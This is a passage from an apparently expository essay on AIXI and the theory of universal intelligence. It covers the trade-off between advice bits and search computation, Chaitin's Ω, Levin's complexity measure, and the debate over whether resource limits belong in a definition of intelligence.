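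Input does not easily raise this ceiling either. The essay describes a hypothetical light in the sky that flashes the correct answer to every halting question. No such light exists in a computable universe, and even if one did, an agent could use it only by already trusting it, because the agent could not check all the answers.

### Bits in exchange for computation

In an older mailing-list message, Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, asked whether a simpler program could make up for missing knowledge with brute-force computation. For blind search, AIXItl's cost gives an exact rate of exchange. Trying every program of $l$ bits for $t$ steps takes about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. If a designer supplies $s$ bits of the right program in advance, the search has to cover only the remaining $l-s$ bits and takes

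$$t\cdot 2^{\,l-s}$$

steps, so each bit supplied halves the search. The table shows the effect for a program of 80 bits, with $t=2^{20}$ and a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second.

| Bits supplied | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2<sup>100</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 20 | 2<sup>80</sup> | 14 days |
| 40 | 2<sup>60</sup> | about 1 second |
| 60 | 2<sup>40</sup> | about 1 microsecond |

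Any true statement that rules out half the remaining candidates is worth one bit of advice, so the advice does not have to be the program's first bits. Veness and colleagues supplied a great deal of such advice when they restricted the hypotheses of MC-AIXI-CTW to trees over the recent history. Wrong advice removes the right program from the search, so no amount of computation will find it.

Faster computers make up for missing advice only slowly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. A tenfold increase lets a blind search cover 3.3 more bits, so a search that gained the full benefit would cover 33 more bits after a decade, or about four characters of text. They write that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need "very rapidly growing compute resources"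 for linear improvements in intelligence.

Advice can reduce the experience an agent needs, as well as the computation. In Hutter's theory, the agent can receive advice, such as a manual, as ordinary data in the first cycle. If a complete description of the environment takes 10,000 bits, but only 200 bits given the manual, then the manual lowers the limit on AIXI's total prediction error from about 6,900 to about 140. The manual could also contain special-purpose algorithms, though Hutter says it would then be cheating to claim that AIXI had none. He calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp".

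Blind search is the least efficient way to find a program, because finding a nearly correct candidate doesn't help locate the correct one. *Complexity and Intelligence* mentions an estimate that 10<sup>44</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. A blind search of that many candidates could find a program of about 146 bits, far fewer than the 10<sup>7</sup> bits that Mahoney gives for the human genome. Evolution could get so much further because partly successful organisms survive and pass on what works, so each generation builds on earlier ones.

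Computation can replace bits of information only if the search has a way to test whether a program is the right one. AIXItl tests programs with proofs, and evolution tests them by survival. No calculation identifies the 100-bit password, so each candidate has to be tried in the world, which takes one cycle per guess.

Hutter considered a case in which a few bits save more computation than any formula can express. The number Ω, which can be defined in one line, is the probability that a program stops if coin tosses decide its bits. If the only possible programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 0 and 110 stop, then Ω is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. Somebody who knows these three digits can run all four programs until the ones that have stopped account for a probability of 1/2 + 1/8. The other two will never stop, because one more would make the total larger than Ω. In the same way, the first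 $n$ digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to $n$ bits stop, and no program much shorter than $n$ bits can compute those digits.

Hutter suggested that evolution might have stored something like Ω in our genes. Intelligence would then be complicated, and no one could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of AI, even in principle. Taken literally, this is implausible, because natural selection has no test for the digits of Ω beyond the first few. It is more plausible that the genome contains many bits that a designer starting from AIXI's equation could recover only with an enormous search.

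Leonid Levin, who described an optimal way to search through programs in 1973, also defined a measure that combines program length and running time. Levin's measure of a string $x$ is the smallest value of $\text{length}(p)+\log_2\text{time}(p)$ among all programs $p$ that print $x$. One more bit of length adds as much to this sum as doubling the running time, as in the speed prior of Filan and colleagues. A 130-bit program that takes 2<sup>20</sup> steps therefore has a smaller sum (150) than a 100-bit program that takes 2<sup>60</sup> steps (160). Two to the power of this sum is roughly the number of steps a blind search needs to reach the program. Unlike description length, Levin's measure is computable, because a search can drop every program whose sum exceeds that of the best one found so far. It also includes running time, which description length ignores, so AlphaZero after one game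 and after 10<sup>20</sup> games can differ by up to about 66 bits on Levin's measure, since 10<sup>20</sup> is about 2<sup>66</sup>.

### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

Hutter and Legg first define intelligence without limits on computation and leave computational efficiency for later. Hutter calls the separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. As a precedent, he cites how researchers scaled Solomonoff's method down to the minimum description length principle, a practical rule for choosing the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. He hoped AIXI could serve as a "supermodel" for deriving specialised agents in the same way, and MC-AIXI-CTW is one result of that approach.

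Pei Wang, who developed the reasoning system NARS, rejects this order of work. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, an agent with unlimited computation does not face the problem that intelligence solves, because it never has to decide what is worth computing, so AIXI would be an ideal of something other than intelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention a related theory by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, which defines the best decision for an agent that can process only a limited amount of information.

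In 2007, Legg and Hutter replied to the objection that a definition of intelligence should account for limited resources. They argued that if these limits are unavoidable, they apply to every real agent and the definition does not need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they wrote, it would be strange to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They added that people do not usually judge intelligence relative to resources, so a rat with human abilities would not be considered more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

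The rat example is convincing for a score that compares results, but such a score doesn't measure how hard the results are to achieve. If the environment doesn't penalize time, a chess program that searches every continuation for longer than the age of the universe scores the same as one that finds the same moves in a second. Nearly all the work of building a chess program goes into getting from the first to the second. The argument from brevity relies on a definition that ignores this difference, so it cannot settle whether a useful intelligence would be simple.

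Including resource limits in the definition also has a drawback, because somebody has to choose the budget. In the toy decision with the slow program X, the best agent with 2<sup>20</sup> steps per cycle presses right and the best agent with 2<sup>60</sup> steps presses left. The best agent depends on the budget, and changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two agents. The definition would also have to specify which operations count as one step, which again means choosing a machine.
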